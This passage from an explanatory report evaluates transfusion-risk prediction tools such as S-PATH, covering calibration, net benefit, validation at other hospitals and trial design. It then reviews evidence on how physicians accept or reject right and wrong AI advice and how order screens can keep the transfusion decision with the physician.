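Held-out records share the faults of the training records. If an input reveals the transfusion decision, it does so in both sets, which inflates the model's test score. Seyahian, Taylor-Rowan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk assessment tools for predicting transfusion in surgery*, reviewed 67 tools and judged 51 of 56 development exercises to be at high risk of bias, often because of how the developers had analyzed their data. The development of S-PATH was one of the five they did not judge to be at high risk.

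### Calibration

AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, note that dividing all of a model's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged. A patient with a 20% risk of transfusion would then have a predicted risk of 0.2%, too low for anyone to prepare blood for her.

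Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of 400 patients with a predicted risk of about 5%, about 20 should receive red cells. The simplest check is to divide the number of patients who had the outcome by the number the model predicted. Van Calster and colleagues did this for a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumor is malignant. The model's AUROC was 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than it predicted.

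Errors can cancel out and still give a ratio of exactly 1, for example if a model overstates high risks and understates low ones. A calibration plot shows such errors by comparing observed frequency with predicted risk over the whole range. The plot still describes groups of patients, though, and no model in practice is well calibrated for every combination of patient characteristics.

Calibration is especially important when the decision stays with a physician, who may weigh a displayed risk of 6% against information the model doesn't include. Yet half of the 50 papers that Seyahian and colleagues reviewed did not describe calibration, and only 17 used a plot to assess it.

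Lou and colleagues published calibration plots for S-PATH, but their main comparison with the procedure list does not depend on calibration. At each hospital, they set the cutoffs so that both methods would catch 96% of the patients who received red cells. Halving every risk S-PATH predicted would therefore not have changed the result. Calibration matters when a hospital starts using the model, because it has to pick a cutoff before it knows who will receive blood. If the model is miscalibrated, that cutoff will flag too many patients or too few.

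### Usefulness at a chosen cutoff

A well-calibrated model can still be useless if it never changes a decision for the better. Net benefit measures usefulness by counting the patients whom a model correctly flags and subtracting a penalty for those it flags unnecessarily:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients, TP (true positives) is the number flagged who later receive blood, and FP (false positives) is the number flagged who do not. The cutoff p is the risk of transfusion at which a type and screen becomes worthwhile. A cutoff of 2% means clinicians would accept 49 unnecessary tests to have blood ready for one patient who needs it in surgery, so each unnecessary test offsets 1/49 of a true positive.

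Suppose surgeons perform 1,000 operations, 50 patients receive red cells, and p is 2%.

| Strategy | Patients flagged | Transfused patients caught | Unnecessary tests | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized model | 325 | 48 | 277 | 0.042 |
| Procedure list | 516 | 48 | 468 | 0.038 |
| Test everyone | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 0.031 |
| Test no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model's advantage over the list is equivalent to catching about four more patients per 1,000 with no extra tests. Testing everyone would catch the two patients the model misses, but it would add 673 unnecessary tests, more than the 98 that catching two patients would justify at 49 tests per patient.

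The same example shows the harm from poor calibration. A faulty version of the model might rank patients equally well but report only a fifth of each patient's true risk. With a cutoff of 2%, it would flag only patients whose true risk is above 10%. If it flags 120 patients and 38 of them receive blood, its net benefit is 0.036, which is lower than the procedure list's, although its AUROC has not changed.

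Van Calster and colleagues recommend calculating net benefit over a range of reasonable cutoffs, because clinicians disagree about how many unnecessary tests are acceptable. They object to choosing a cutoff to reach a fixed sensitivity (the share of transfused patients whom the model catches). Lou and colleagues did this, using expert opinion to set the target at 96%. Their comparison of S-PATH with the list is still fair, since at equal sensitivity the method that orders fewer tests is better however one weighs the errors. But it does not show that 96% is the right target everywhere. At the median hospital, 1.5% of patients received red cells and S-PATH flagged 32.5%, or roughly 23 tests for each transfused patient it caught. A quarter of the hospitals transfused 0.6% of patients or fewer. If S-PATH flagged the same share of patients at a hospital that transfused 0.6%, it would order about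 56 tests for each transfused patient it caught.

The fixed target of catching 96% of transfused patients also affects how many tests S-PATH seems to save. Guidelines support a type and screen for procedures with a past transfusion rate above, say, 5%. According to Lou, a list with that cutoff caught only 84% of transfused patients in the 2019 records. To reach 96%, the researchers had to lower the cutoff, which increases the number of tests the list recommends. A hospital that strictly follows the 5% rule might therefore save fewer tests with S-PATH than the comparison suggests, but its number of missed patients might fall by more.

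### Other hospitals

A tool's good results at one hospital may depend on that hospital's patients, laboratory or surgeons' habits. In the review by Seyahian and colleagues, the average AUROC was 0.82 in development and 0.74 in external tests. Different tools contributed to the two averages, which makes the drop less certain. After the reviewers removed duplicate groups of patients, the figures were 0.84 and 0.80, and chance could explain the difference. But a fixed cutoff can fail at a new hospital even when the tool still ranks patients well, as happened with the TRANSFUSE score in Boston.

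S-PATH's results have been consistent across sets of records. In each test, S-PATH and the method it was compared with were both set to identify about 96% of the patients who received transfusions.

| Test | Operations | AUROC, S-PATH and list | Type and screens recommended, S-PATH and list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry, 2019 | About 1.08 million | 0.924 and 0.888 | 36% and 57% |
| Developers' own hospital, 2020 | About 16,000 | 0.939 and 0.908 | 31% and 46% |
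| 45 US hospitals, 2020–2021 (medians) | 3,275,956 | 0.929 and 0.857 | 32.5% and 51.6% |

*National Multi-Institutional Validation of a Surgical Transfusion Risk Prediction Model* adds results for 414 hospitals, where the AUROC was 0.910 without local adjustment and 0.925 with it. These results are weaker evidence that S-PATH works elsewhere than those from the 45 hospitals, because the records came from the registry that supplied the training data. The 45 hospitals belong to a different network, which collects data directly from electronic records.

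Lou and colleagues used the same model at all 45 hospitals without retraining it. The model adapts to each hospital through a single input, the hospital's past transfusion rate for the planned procedure. If a hospital transfused 6 of 60 patients during removal of the esophagus from 2016 to 2019, the input for its next such patient is 10%. Using each surgeon's own rate instead did not meaningfully improve the predictions. The researchers excluded the 2.1% of cases whose rate came from fewer than 50 operations, because they considered those rates unreliable. A hospital would need another way to decide on blood for these unusual operations.

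Across all 45 hospitals, S-PATH would have recommended 631,655 fewer type and screens than the list, which would have saved about $10 million at Medicare rates. But in Lou's preliminary results for 48 hospitals, S-PATH's rate of recommending tests ranged from 50.5 percentage points below the list's at one hospital to 8.8 points above it at another. The lowest AUROC was 0.836. At one hospital the model identified only 75% of transfused patients despite the target of 96%, perhaps because so few patients there received blood that missing one lowered the percentage substantially.

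In the published study, S-PATH's performance varied more at hospitals with fewer operations, and Lou and colleagues advise hospitals, especially small ones, to validate the model locally before using it. Small hospitals are also the least able to do this because they have few transfused patients. A hospital with 5,000 operations a year and a transfusion rate of 0.6% has 30 a year. If S-PATH catches 29 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 83% to 99%. Small hospitals could pool their data, but poor performance at one hospital might again be hidden in the pooled result. The study is also of limited use to them because most of its community hospitals were in Michigan and large academic centers were overrepresented.

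Seyahian and colleagues concluded that no existing tool was suitable for routine use in surgery. Their search ended in July 2023, before the results from the 45 hospitals, which address their complaint about external testing in the case of S-PATH. They also noted that researchers seldom compare tools with clinicians' own judgment. The 45-hospital study could not make that comparison either, because its data did not reliably record which tests clinicians had ordered.

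### Silent running beside usual care

In a silent run, the model makes predictions for current patients using data as they arrive, but clinicians do not see the predictions. Old records can include a hemoglobin result from the morning of surgery, which a nurse in a clinic a week earlier would not have yet. Lou lists the timing of laboratory tests among S-PATH's limitations. A silent run also reveals faults such as a laboratory result that reaches the model in the wrong units.

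It also allows a comparison with clinicians' decisions for the same patients. Suppose 50 patients are transfused in 1,000 operations. Clinicians order a type and screen for 46 of those 50, and the model flags 48 of them.

| Transfused patients | Model flags | Model does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician orders test | 45 | 1 |
| Clinician does not order test | 3 | 1 |

A hospital that replaced its clinicians' judgment with the model would catch two more patients. If clinicians keep the decision and use the model well, they could catch 49, because they would add the three patients they had overlooked and still test the one the model missed. How much the model can add as an adviser depends on how much its errors overlap with the clinicians' errors, which can't be worked out from separate accuracy figures for each.

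The International Anesthesia Research Society gave Lou a research award in 2022 for a project that included a six-month silent run of S-PATH. The researchers planned to record its recommendations for all patients before surgery and compare them with usual care. They had published no results by early December 2026, so it remains unclear how S-PATH compares with the clinicians it is meant to advise.

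### The randomized trial

Only a study in which clinicians see the advice can show whether they act on it and whether patients benefit. S-PATH's trial began on October 28, 2025, at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis, where its developers had tested it on records from 2020. The trial aims to enroll 50 clinicians from the clinics that assess patients before surgery, according to Syfrah (2025), a website that reproduces the trial's registry entry.

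The trial has a stepped-wedge design. All participants begin with usual care and switch to the tool at different, randomly chosen times. Suppose four groups switch in months 3, 6, 9 and 12. In month 7, two groups have the tool and two do not, so investigators can compare them under the same conditions. Everyone eventually gets the tool, which makes the trial more acceptable to a hospital that wants the tool. But more groups have the tool in later months, so the analysis has to separate its effect from any trend in transfusion orders. As in the alert trials, clinicians with the tool may also influence colleagues who don't have it yet.

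The main outcome is how often clinicians order a type and screen at the clinic visit. A drop would show that S-PATH changes what clinicians order at that visit, but someone else might still order the test later. The investigators therefore also count patients who have a valid test when surgery begins, as MedPath's *AI-driven Clinical Decision Support for Perioperative Blood Orders* explains. If the anesthesia team orders the missing tests on the morning of surgery, the hospital saves nothing and may have less time to find compatible blood.

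The main safety outcome is the use of emergency-release blood, which staff give when a patient cannot wait for the usual tests. The investigators also count transfusions in patients without a valid type and screen at the start of surgery. These outcomes are rare, so it is hard to show that the tool is safe. If usual care misses 2 transfused patients per 1,000 operations, a simple randomized trial would need about 11,700 operations in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. A stepped-wedge trial would probably need more, because patients of the same clinician tend to receive similar care.

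Liang (2025) describes a randomized pilot of SmartAlert in 9,270 admissions. SmartAlert is a model that predicts when a repeat blood count would show little change. A study of that size can measure a change in how many tests clinicians order, but it would be too small to answer a safety question like the one about S-PATH.

The investigators planned to finish collecting data on the main outcome on December 1, 2026, and had published no results by early December. Even a favorable result would not show whether S-PATH works at a hospital that did not help develop it.

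Other models in transfusion medicine have not shown that they help patients either. Maynard, Farrington and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Implementation in Transfusion Medicine*, searched for studies since January 2022 that had put a model into actual clinical use. The review, published in *Transfusion Medicine Reviews* in January 2026, screened 1,243 records and found three:

- A laboratory tool that predicts low iron stores in adults with anemia, which one laboratory ran for 21 days.
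- A smartphone app that estimates hemoglobin from pictures of fingernails, with more than 200,000 users.
- A smartphone tool that predicts what trauma patients will need for resuscitation, which five centers piloted.

None of the three studies showed better clinical outcomes or lower costs. This mostly reflects a lack of evidence, not a failure of the tools, because 21 days is too short to learn whether treating iron deficiency reduces transfusions, and the trauma pilot mainly examined feasibility and user satisfaction. The review found no deployed model that advises physicians on whether to give red cells to a stable patient on a ward.

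Hospitals sometimes adopt a model before such evidence exists. Since 2023, Singapore General Hospital has used CARES-ML, which predicts death and long intensive-care stays after surgery. *Adoption and Acceptability of a Machine Learning–Based Risk Assessment Algorithm (CARES-ML)* (Thai, 2026) reports interviews with 27 of the model's users in 2025. Their reasons for distrusting it included the limited evidence of its effect on clinical outcomes.

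### Performance drift

A model that passes a trial can get worse afterward as patients, surgery or laboratory methods change, which is called performance drift. In June 2026, for example, researchers reported that routine use of tranexamic acid, a drug that slows the breakdown of blood clots, may reduce red-cell transfusions, based on a trial in more than 8,200 surgical patients at 10 Canadian hospitals (AABB's *Hospital-Wide TXA Policy May Reduce Transfusions in Major Noncardiac Surgery* (2026)). If a hospital adopts such a policy, a model trained on its earlier operations could overestimate the risk of transfusion.

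S-PATH can adapt if the hospital updates its past transfusion rates, but only gradually. Suppose the hospital uses the four most recent years, as in the 45-hospital test, and the rate for some operation drops from 10% to 6%. A year later, the average will still be about 9%. Using only the latest year would remove this lag but could leave too few operations to calculate a rate. The hospital with 60 esophagus operations in four years would have about 15 in the latest year, well below the minimum of 50.

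Staff who monitor only AUROC could miss this drift, because the model's ranking of patients may barely change while its predicted risks become too high. A monthly comparison of predicted and observed transfusions is more likely to detect it. A hospital that expects 50 transfused patients a month will often see anything from 36 to 64 by chance, so even a 20% drop would take about four months to detect reliably. The hospital should also monitor missing inputs, which can reveal a broken data connection within a day.

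### When the tool changes its own test

Once clinicians act on a model's advice, the outcomes used to check the model are no longer independent of that advice. For example, according to the S-PATH trial's description on MedPath, the lack of a type and screen may prevent discretionary transfusions during surgery. If no matched blood is ready, an anesthesiologist may decide that a borderline patient can do without a transfusion.

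In the example with 1,000 operations, the model identifies 48 of the 50 patients who would receive red cells under usual care. Suppose the other two transfusions are discretionary. After launch, neither patient has a type and screen or receives blood, so the model appears to identify 48 of 48. Its measured sensitivity rises from 96% to 100%, although its predictions are the same. The measured sensitivity is 100% whether the tool has prevented two unnecessary transfusions or harmed two patients who would have benefited from blood.

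Flagging a patient can change whether she receives a transfusion. A team that has matched blood ready because of the warning may be quicker to transfuse, which makes the prediction come true. Clinicians may instead treat the patient's anemia before surgery, and if she then gets through the operation without a transfusion, the prediction counts as a false alarm. The more transfusions a model helps prevent in this way, the less accurate it can appear.

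These effects also carry over into later predictions. If fewer patients receive blood because fewer have a type and screen, the hospital's recorded transfusion rates fall, and S-PATH will recommend still fewer tests after its next update. The problem is more direct for a model that advises on transfusion itself, because its prediction counts as correct when the physician follows its advice.

A hospital can limit the problem by continuing to withhold the model's advice for a small random sample of patients, whose clinicians would decide as before. Outcomes in that sample would show how accurate the model is when its advice has not influenced care, and comparing them with other patients' outcomes would show whether the advice still helps. This seems acceptable for type and screens because patients in the sample still get ordinary care. Detecting rare harms would take a large sample or years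 of data, so the hospital should also review every use of emergency-release blood and every delay in finding compatible blood. These reviews can identify patients who needed blood that nobody had prepared, which the transfusion count does not show.

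## How physicians respond to right and wrong advice

A physician can err by accepting a wrong recommendation or by rejecting a right one. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice even when other available information shows it to be wrong, leads to the first mistake. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* divides the errors caused by this bias into errors of commission, in which a clinician follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which she fails to act because nothing prompted her. A physician may make an error of commission by giving a unit because the screen displays "80%", or an error of omission by not considering a transfusion for a heart attack patient with a hemoglobin of 8.8 g/dL because no alert appeared.

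### Two rates instead of one

The override rate cannot show which way a physician errs. That takes two rates:

acceptance of right advice = right recommendations accepted ÷ all right recommendations

rejection of wrong advice = wrong recommendations rejected ÷ all wrong recommendations

Suppose a program makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations about transfusion, of which 80 are right, and three physicians respond to them.

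| Physician | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Override rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 20% | 100 |
| B | 60 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 20% | 60 |
| C | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 0% | 80 |

A and B have the same override rate, but B would do better to follow C and accept everything. A physician's judgment improves on blind acceptance only if she rejects more wrong recommendations than right ones. If she rejects 10% of the right advice here, she loses 8 correct decisions and has to catch at least 9 of the 20 errors to come out ahead. If the program were right 95 times in 100, the same habit would cost her 9 or 10 correct decisions, and she could not make up for them even by catching all 5 errors. (The count treats all mistakes as equal, though withholding blood from a bleeding patient is usually worse than giving one unnecessary unit.)

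To calculate either rate, researchers need to know which recommendations were right, and hospital records rarely show that. They therefore run experiments in which they deliberately make some of the recommendations wrong.

### Transfusion advice in simulated emergencies

Most such experiments concern diagnosis, but *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested advice on transfusion. The researchers recruited 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians from six US health systems. Each watched 12 simulated cases of injured children, based on real patients, and had about two minutes per case to decide whether the child needed blood or brain surgery. Three cases came with no software support, three with a display that organized the findings, and six with the same display plus a recommendation on each treatment. Three of those 12 recommendations were deliberately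 wrong. For blood, the researchers judged correctness by whether the child had needed a transfusion, not whether the child had received one. Two physicians reviewed the charts, and the team dropped four cases on which the two disagreed.

Clinicians decided correctly more often with recommendations than with no support (odds ratio 1.80, 95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). The display alone did not clearly improve their decisions. Some of the gain may not be due to the recommendations, which appeared only at the end of each case. When clinicians settled on an answer before then, they were right 64% of the time in cases with recommendations and 55% of the time in cases with the display alone, although the screens were identical up to that point.

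In about a third of instances, clinicians had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. In the rest, the final answer agreed with right advice in 132 of 203 instances (65%) and disagreed with wrong advice in 36 of 71 (51%). These figures resemble rates of accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, but they are weak evidence of how clinicians responded to the advice, because most had chosen their answer before they saw it.

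The more informative cases are those in which clinicians had already answered and then saw advice that contradicted them. They switched in only 15 of 66 instances when they were wrong and the advice was right, and they kept their answer in 29 of 31 when they were right and the advice was wrong. This is anchoring, in which people give too much weight to whatever they considered first, and it made these clinicians resist good advice as well as bad. The numbers are small and combine blood transfusion cases with brain surgery cases.

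Physicians who see an alert while ordering a transfusion also already have a plan, so anchoring may partly explain the high override rates at hospitals such as Stanford. However, a physician on a ward has more than two minutes to decide and may be more willing to reconsider.

### When the advice comes first

Physicians seem much more likely to be misled by wrong advice if they see it before making up their own minds. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists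 rated 82% and 46% correctly.

In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the researcher Xu reports that order also matters in text-based tasks: both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first.

Time pressure appears to make people rely more on whichever came first, the advice or their own judgment. Mastrianni and colleagues cite one study in which people shown a wrong prediction at the start moved further away from it when they had more time. In another, people who had already decided were more likely to accept later advice when they had more time. None of these participants were clinicians.

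Training gives physicians only limited protection against wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critically evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases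 was about 28 points.

Every physician in the trial had access to some advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a study suggesting that it can be. In that simulated diagnostic experiment with 223 health professionals, incorrect recommendations made diagnoses less accurate than they were without AI.

The problem also occurs outside simulations. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more reassuring result from a real-world trial of a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. It found no detectable difference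 between the notes of physicians who had received the chatbot's assessments and those who had not. This is evidence that physicians did not copy the assessments wholesale, though the result could also mean that they ignored them.

In the experiments in *Do as AI say*, physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate diagnostic advice, whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human. Those with less expertise in the task were especially likely to agree with it. A resident who follows a wrong recommendation from software might just as easily have followed one from a senior colleague, but software can repeat the same mistake across a whole hospital.

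### Why physicians reject right advice

Wrongly rejecting AI advice attracts less attention than wrongly accepting it, perhaps because it looks like independent judgment. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* provides one of the clearer measurements. Clinicians assessed images, saw an AI diagnosis and could then revise their own. They disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments and rejected its diagnosis in 104 of these. Their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of the 104. Professors rejected the advice more often than residents did, in about a third of disagreements, but were right in only 11 of those 26 cases.

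Algorithm aversion is the reluctance to follow software even when it is more accurate. According to Medical Economics, about 75% of studies on the subject have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. It may help explain why, in a 2024 randomized trial described in *AI Consilium (2026)*, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well on its own.

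In 2016, a hospital in Wisconsin added a calculator to its order form for red cells that works out how many units a patient needs from body weight and current hemoglobin or hematocrit. Connor, Raife and colleagues (2018) report in *The blood utilization calculator, a target‐based electronic decision support algorithm* that physicians accepted the calculator's dose in 49% of orders. Blood use still fell by 19% after the hospital introduced the calculator and a one-unit default.

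Choudhury, Asan and Medow (2022), in *Clinicians’ Perceptions of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Blood Utilization Calculator*, interviewed ten clinicians who regularly used the calculator. The clinicians typically trusted it when its recommendation matched their own judgment and bypassed it when it did not. Software that physicians follow only when they already agree with it cannot improve their decisions. A few did remember changing their minds, for instance from two units to one. Some had also tried the calculator on children and on patients with sickle cell disease, for whom its developers had not designed it, and formed a poor opinion of it.

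Some of the rejected doses were wrong. The calculator works toward a hemoglobin target that the clinician selects, so it can do the arithmetic correctly and still recommend the wrong dose for the patient. The 49% acceptance rate therefore covers both right and wrong advice.

Physicians also learn to reject advice after repeated false alarms. If nine alerts in ten are mistaken, a physician who dismisses all of them unread makes the right decision 90% of the time and saves herself work, but she also dismisses the one that is correct. This habit is hard to break with training because it usually saves her work without causing a mistake.

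Fear of blame can make physicians reluctant to override the software, but also reluctant to use it. Clinicians told Mastrianni and colleagues that they worried about the legal consequences of overriding a recommendation, especially if the hospital's records preserved it. One surgical resident wrote, "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says." But physicians are also responsible if they follow bad advice, which gives them a reason to avoid the software. Choudhury (2022), in *Factors influencing clinicians' willingness to use an AI-based clinical decision support system*, surveyed 119 users of the Wisconsin calculator, four fifths of them residents. Those who considered it riskier were less inclined to use it. On average, though, users disagreed that it put them or their patients at risk, so this fear is unlikely to be the main reason they rejected half of the doses it recommended.

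### Explanations and citations

Explanations have not reliably helped physicians spot bad advice, although developers often hope they will. In a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, published in JAMA in 2023 and summarized in *AI Consilium*, clinicians diagnosed written cases with help from AI models, some of which the researchers had systematically biased. The biased models made clinicians less accurate, and showing them images of what a model had relied on did not remove the harm. Later results have been mixed. Mastrianni and colleagues cite studies in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice and others in which they increased it. Xu found that physicians deferred especially strongly when they saw a language model's explanation before forming their own view.

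In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw a language model's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether any source supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The next table covers the cases in which only the physician's first answer or only the model's answer was right.

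| Physician's response | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the model's right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept her own right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians were more willing to correct their own mistakes when the sources seemed to support the advice, but they were also more willing to abandon a correct answer. This may be partly because physicians who already found the advice convincing judged its sources more generously. The researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive sources at random, so they could not tell how much the sources themselves influenced physicians.

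Physicians still had good reason to pay attention to the sources. When most reviewers judged at least one of them supportive, the model was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. But a genuine source can still mislead if it does not fit the patient. For example, transfusion software could cite TRICC to support a 7 g/dL threshold for someone with a heart attack. A physician who opened the paper would find the threshold but might not notice the possible exception for patients like hers.

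Explaining advice to physicians is also different from telling them how far to trust it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial with 72 physicians, showing accuracy ratings beside a language model's recommendations raised diagnostic scores by 7.6 percentage points (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

### Loss of skill

A physician needs skills to catch an error, and she may practice them less once software does part of the work. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for a loss of skill at four Polish centers that began using AI to detect polyps in late 2021. They compared more than 1,400 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Endoscopists found an adenoma, a growth that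 can become cancer, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before and 22.4% after. HMP Global Learning Network gives a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop.

After the change, the centers decided at random which colonoscopies would use AI, according to The Hospitalist. Endoscopists therefore could not have lowered the detection rate in the other colonoscopies by saving the tool for the patients most likely to have polyps. But the study was observational, and the patients or the workload may have differed between the two periods. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

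Three months is also a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill. The researchers suggest that endoscopists became less motivated and less focused when working without AI. Such a lapse of attention could be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but it would harm patients just as much while it lasted.

Deciding on a transfusion involves little visual searching, so the size of the Polish result can't be applied to it. But one user of the Wisconsin calculator did tell the interviewers, "now I don't have to think". Little is lost if she no longer works out how many units will raise hemoglobin by 2 g/dL. It would be worse if physicians stopped asking patients whether they are breathless or checking for hidden bleeding, since the software cannot do either. Physicians would then be out of practice at making the hardest decisions, which a model that abstains when its evidence is weak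 would leave to them.

### From diagnosis to a treatment decision

Researchers know the right answer in a diagnostic experiment, but experts disagree about many transfusions, so the rates at which physicians accept right and wrong advice both depend on which experts judge it. Suppose a second group of reviewers looks at the 20 recommendations that physician A rejected and considers 10 of them right. By their standard, A accepted only 80 of 90 right recommendations and made 90 correct decisions instead of 100, although her behavior was the same. Mastrianni and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out the cases on which their reviewers disagreed, but physicians may want advice most in those cases. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, which included the question of whether to transfuse, measured how often a model repeated its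 own recommendation over five runs and how often different models agreed.

Advice on treatment is also harder to check. A radiologist can look at the mammogram again, but a physician cannot find out how her patient would have fared without blood. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* links greater deference to advice that is harder to check, which suggests that automation bias could be worse for transfusion than for diagnosis. But many physicians have firm transfusion habits, and the Wisconsin users mostly kept to theirs. The diagnostic experiments make it likely that wrong advice would mislead some physicians about transfusion, but they cannot show how many.

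Clinicians may also use treatment advice mainly to confirm what they already intend to do. This was the most common form of agreement in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of decisions about fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Few participants just adopted the AI's plan. Confirmation can still do harm if, for example, a surgeon who already plans to transfuse the woman with the new hip at 7.6 g/dL sees a prediction of 80%, feels surer and skips the conversation that would have changed the plan.

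In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) used an invented disease and drug to test whether physicians discover bad advice by watching what happens to their patients. In their first experiment, 105 physicians saw 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI system had labeled as highly or barely sensitive to the drug. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in each group 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

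The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct answer for both was 50, because 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians were almost exactly right about the second group, whom they had often left untreated. In the first group, they left only about 3 of 30 patients untreated, and their rating was close to the 70% recovery rate with the drug. They may have credited the drug with every recovery, including those that would have happened anyway. In a second experiment, the physicians failed to notice that the drug had no effect.

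The participants had only the label and the outcomes to go on, and the effect may be weaker in real practice, as Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) notes. But physicians get much poorer feedback from real transfusions, because most patients recover with or without the extra unit and the harms are rare. The British reports show about one serious harm per 13,500 blood components. At that rate, a physician who gave 100 unnecessary units a year would expect to see one serious harm roughly every 135 years.

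## Design choices that keep the decision with the physician

Software can effectively make the transfusion decision even when the physician places the order. A busy resident who sees "do not transfuse" without a reason can follow or reject the advice, but she has no way to judge it. The decision is hers only if she can see what the advice is based on, compare it with what she knows about the patient, and disagree without much trouble. Much of this depends on the order screen. Every design that helps also has a drawback, usually that it takes more time or allows some unnecessary transfusions.

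### The reason before the advice

In the experiments on reliance, people deferred more to advice they saw before forming their own view. A hospital can therefore have physicians select a reason for the transfusion before any recommendation appears. The selected reason also supplies context that laboratory values lack, such as bleeding that nobody has added to the problem list. But people who have already committed to a view also resist good advice, as the clinicians in the simulated emergencies did. The size of either effect on an ordinary ward is unknown.

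The wording of the reasons matters too. Hennepin County Medical Center, a 455-bed trauma hospital in Minneapolis, redesigned its red-cell order form in August 2013, as McKinney, Peters and colleagues describe in *Improving red blood cell orders, utilization, and management* (2015). The old form accepted "Anemia, Hb 7-10 g/dL" as a reason, which covers many hospital patients. Under the new form, physicians could consider transfusion between 7 and 8 g/dL after surgery or in patients with cardiovascular disease, and between 8 and 10 g/dL only in patients with symptoms.

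A list of reasons for transfusion that includes thresholds already works as advice, because a physician who reads the thresholds first may pick the reason that fits the patient's number. To record her own reasoning, the form would have to offer plain categories such as "bleeding" or "chest pain" and show the thresholds after she has chosen one.

Some clinicians will select whatever option gets the order through. *How Do I Use Clinical Decision Support for Patient Blood Management?* (Friedman, 2022) reproduces a sample of the email that NYU Langone Health sends when an order falls outside its criteria without an adequate explanation. In the sample, the clinician had selected "HGB <7.0 g/dL" for a patient whose hemoglobin was 9.4.

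At the University of Colorado Hospital, clinicians ordering a transfusion don't have to select a reason when the patient's hemoglobin is 6.9 g/dL or lower, since such a value is already an accepted reason. *User-Centered Design to Reduce Inappropriate Blood Transfusion Orders* reports that 14 clinicians tried the three planned order forms while thinking aloud before the hospital's alert trial, and that the designers hid the list of reasons in these cases at their suggestion. This saves a click on orders that rarely need questioning, but it also means that a clinician can order blood without explanation for a patient with long-standing anemia who feels well at 6.8 g/dL.

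In the pop-up version, the designers also moved the list into the pop-up so that clinicians would not have to give their reason twice. This was a sensible response to complaints about clicking, but it meant clinicians saw the guideline before giving their reason.

### The facts beside the recommendation

An audit at the University of Utah Hospital found that many transfusions in its neonatal intensive care unit did not comply with the unit's own guidelines. Clinicians said one reason was that they did not have the guidelines in front of them when they ordered. *Designing and implementing a clinical decision support tool to improve compliance* (2026) describes the tool the hospital built in response, which supports red-cell and platelet orders for newborns. The tool is inexpensive and addresses the stated problem, but it may change fewer orders than the audit suggests, because it is easier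 for clinicians to admit that they lacked the guidelines than that they ordered out of habit.

A physician also needs to see how the guideline applies to her patient. The NYU order screen shows the latest hemoglobin result and how old it is, for example 9.4 g/dL from 12 hours ago. A single result doesn't show the trend, so a better screen would show the last few results with their times. It would also list any bleeding or symptoms in the record, with a link to the note that mentions them.

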